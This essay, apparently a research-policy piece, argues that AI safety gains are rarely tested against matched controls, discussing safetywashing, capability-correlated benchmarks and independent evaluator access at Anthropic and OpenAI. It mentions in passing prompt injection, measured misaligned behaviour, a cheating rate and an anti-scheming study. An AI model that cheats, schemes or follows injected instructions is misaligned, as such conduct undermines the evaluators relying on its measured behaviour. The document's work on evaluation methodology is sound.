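A nearly perfect control for testing safeguards is commercially available. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards against misuse. An organisation with access to both could send them the same harmful requests and attribute the difference in responses to the safeguards, because the data, compute and seeds are the same. For the previous generation, Anthropic instead used the shared model to generalise from one release to the other. It measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar. That inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from training, as long as the safeguards don't affect them.

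The *customers* are the reason that would remain if all the others went away. Someone who already uses Opus 5 wants to know what will change if they switch to Opus 5.5. The answer is the total difference between the two, with every change to the recipe included, and the predecessor is exactly the right comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is written for that reader. It claims the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios, and greater resistance than Opus 5 to *prompt injection*, meaning instructions hidden in material that the model reads. An ablation would tell this reader about a model they can't buy. (Anthropic also mentions that it broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks and impossible ones. A wider test is welcome, but scores on it are only comparable with an older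 model's if the older model takes the wider test too.)

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues give three less charitable reasons why capability gains are presented as safety gains. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. Researchers describe their work as safety to appeal to funders. Work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers gets the safety label by default. None of these gives anyone a reason to run an experiment that might show a safety method did nothing. But Ren and colleagues don't measure how common any of the three is, and secrecy and customer demand would be enough on their own to explain the missing controls.

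### Can a norm fix it?

The simplest remedy would be a norm that researchers who propose a safety method test it with the model held constant. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. They argue that if a safety benchmark becomes popular and its scores also rise with capability, there will be strong pressure to improve the score by just building a more capable model.

Their main example is corruption robustness, the study of how well image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures. Early work proposed measures that adjusted for general ability, and later work drifted away from them. Here is how much the choice can matter, with invented numbers:

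| | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier X | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Classifier Y | 90% | 58% | 32 points |

Y classifies more corrupted images correctly only because it is more accurate on images in general. Corruption lowers its accuracy slightly more than it lowers the other classifier's. When researchers report only accuracy on corrupted images (the middle column), a larger classifier counts as a more robust one.

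BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is another example. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and the unbiased answer is that one can't tell. Others include the information needed to answer. Scores on the answerable questions follow capability closely (a correlation of 76.8 percent), while scores on the ambiguous ones don't. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other prominent developers still often use the answerable questions as a safety metric, although BBQ's creators clearly labelled them as a contrast to the ambiguous ones.

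Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, so that researchers don't have to remember to do it themselves. Their example is calibration error, which is essentially the Brier score without the part that rewards accuracy.

Safety benchmarks unrelated to capability are a good idea, but they only help if researchers keep reporting them. Robustness researchers abandoned a measure that controlled for capability, so a reporting norm is needed too. Such a benchmark also addresses only one rival explanation. If model B does better than model A on it, B's extra compute is an unlikely cause, but cleaner data, other post-training changes or luck could still explain the gain. Attributing the gain to the method therefore requires a control, whatever the benchmark.

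The norm of holding the model constant hasn't eroded everywhere. Ren and colleagues mention that it is common in out-of-distribution detection, where the task is to recognise inputs unlike the training data, but they don't explain why it survived there. A likely reason is that many detection methods work on an already trained classifier, so using the same one for every method is easy. If that is right, the norm has a decent chance of holding for filters, system prompts and short fine-tuning runs, but a poor chance for changes to pretraining.

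Drug trials are a harder case, since control groups are expensive and the commercial pressure is enormous. Companies still use them because they generally can't sell a new drug otherwise. Since 1962, US law has required evidence from well-controlled studies that a new drug works. No comparable requirement applies to claims about why a language model is safer. Journals and conferences could create one for research papers by asking for a matched control whenever a paper credits a method, but system cards don't go through that kind of review.

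### What evaluators inside the companies could check

Outside evaluators used to get too little access to help supply a matched control. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement. Over ten business days of API access, it ran five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. The summary explicitly doesn't assess the model's alignment. Access of this kind can show how a model behaves, but not which part of its training is responsible.

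Since then, both companies have given evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

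Under these terms, an evaluator could probably check a control that the company has already run, at least if the access includes training records and the question is within scope. The evaluator wouldn't need a new training run, but would need to see what each arm was trained on, how much compute it got, how many seeds the company used and how many versions it tried before picking one.

Running a new control takes chips, engineers and time on the company's training system. Permission to see what an employee can see doesn't include the right to reserve a few thousand processors, so the company would have to agree to each experiment. Apollo and OpenAI cooperated in this way on their anti-scheming study, though it had no matched control.

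Redaction is the most likely obstacle to publishing the evaluators' findings. When METR assessed how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic (November 2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Details of a training recipe would probably meet the same objection, but the result of an ablation needn't, because an evaluator could confirm it without revealing the safety method. For example, the evaluator could report that the company trained five pairs of models from one base with matched compute, and that the method lowered the rate of cheating by 6 points with a standard error of 2. Other developers couldn't copy the method from that, but the public would know whether the test supported the company's explanation for its safety gain.
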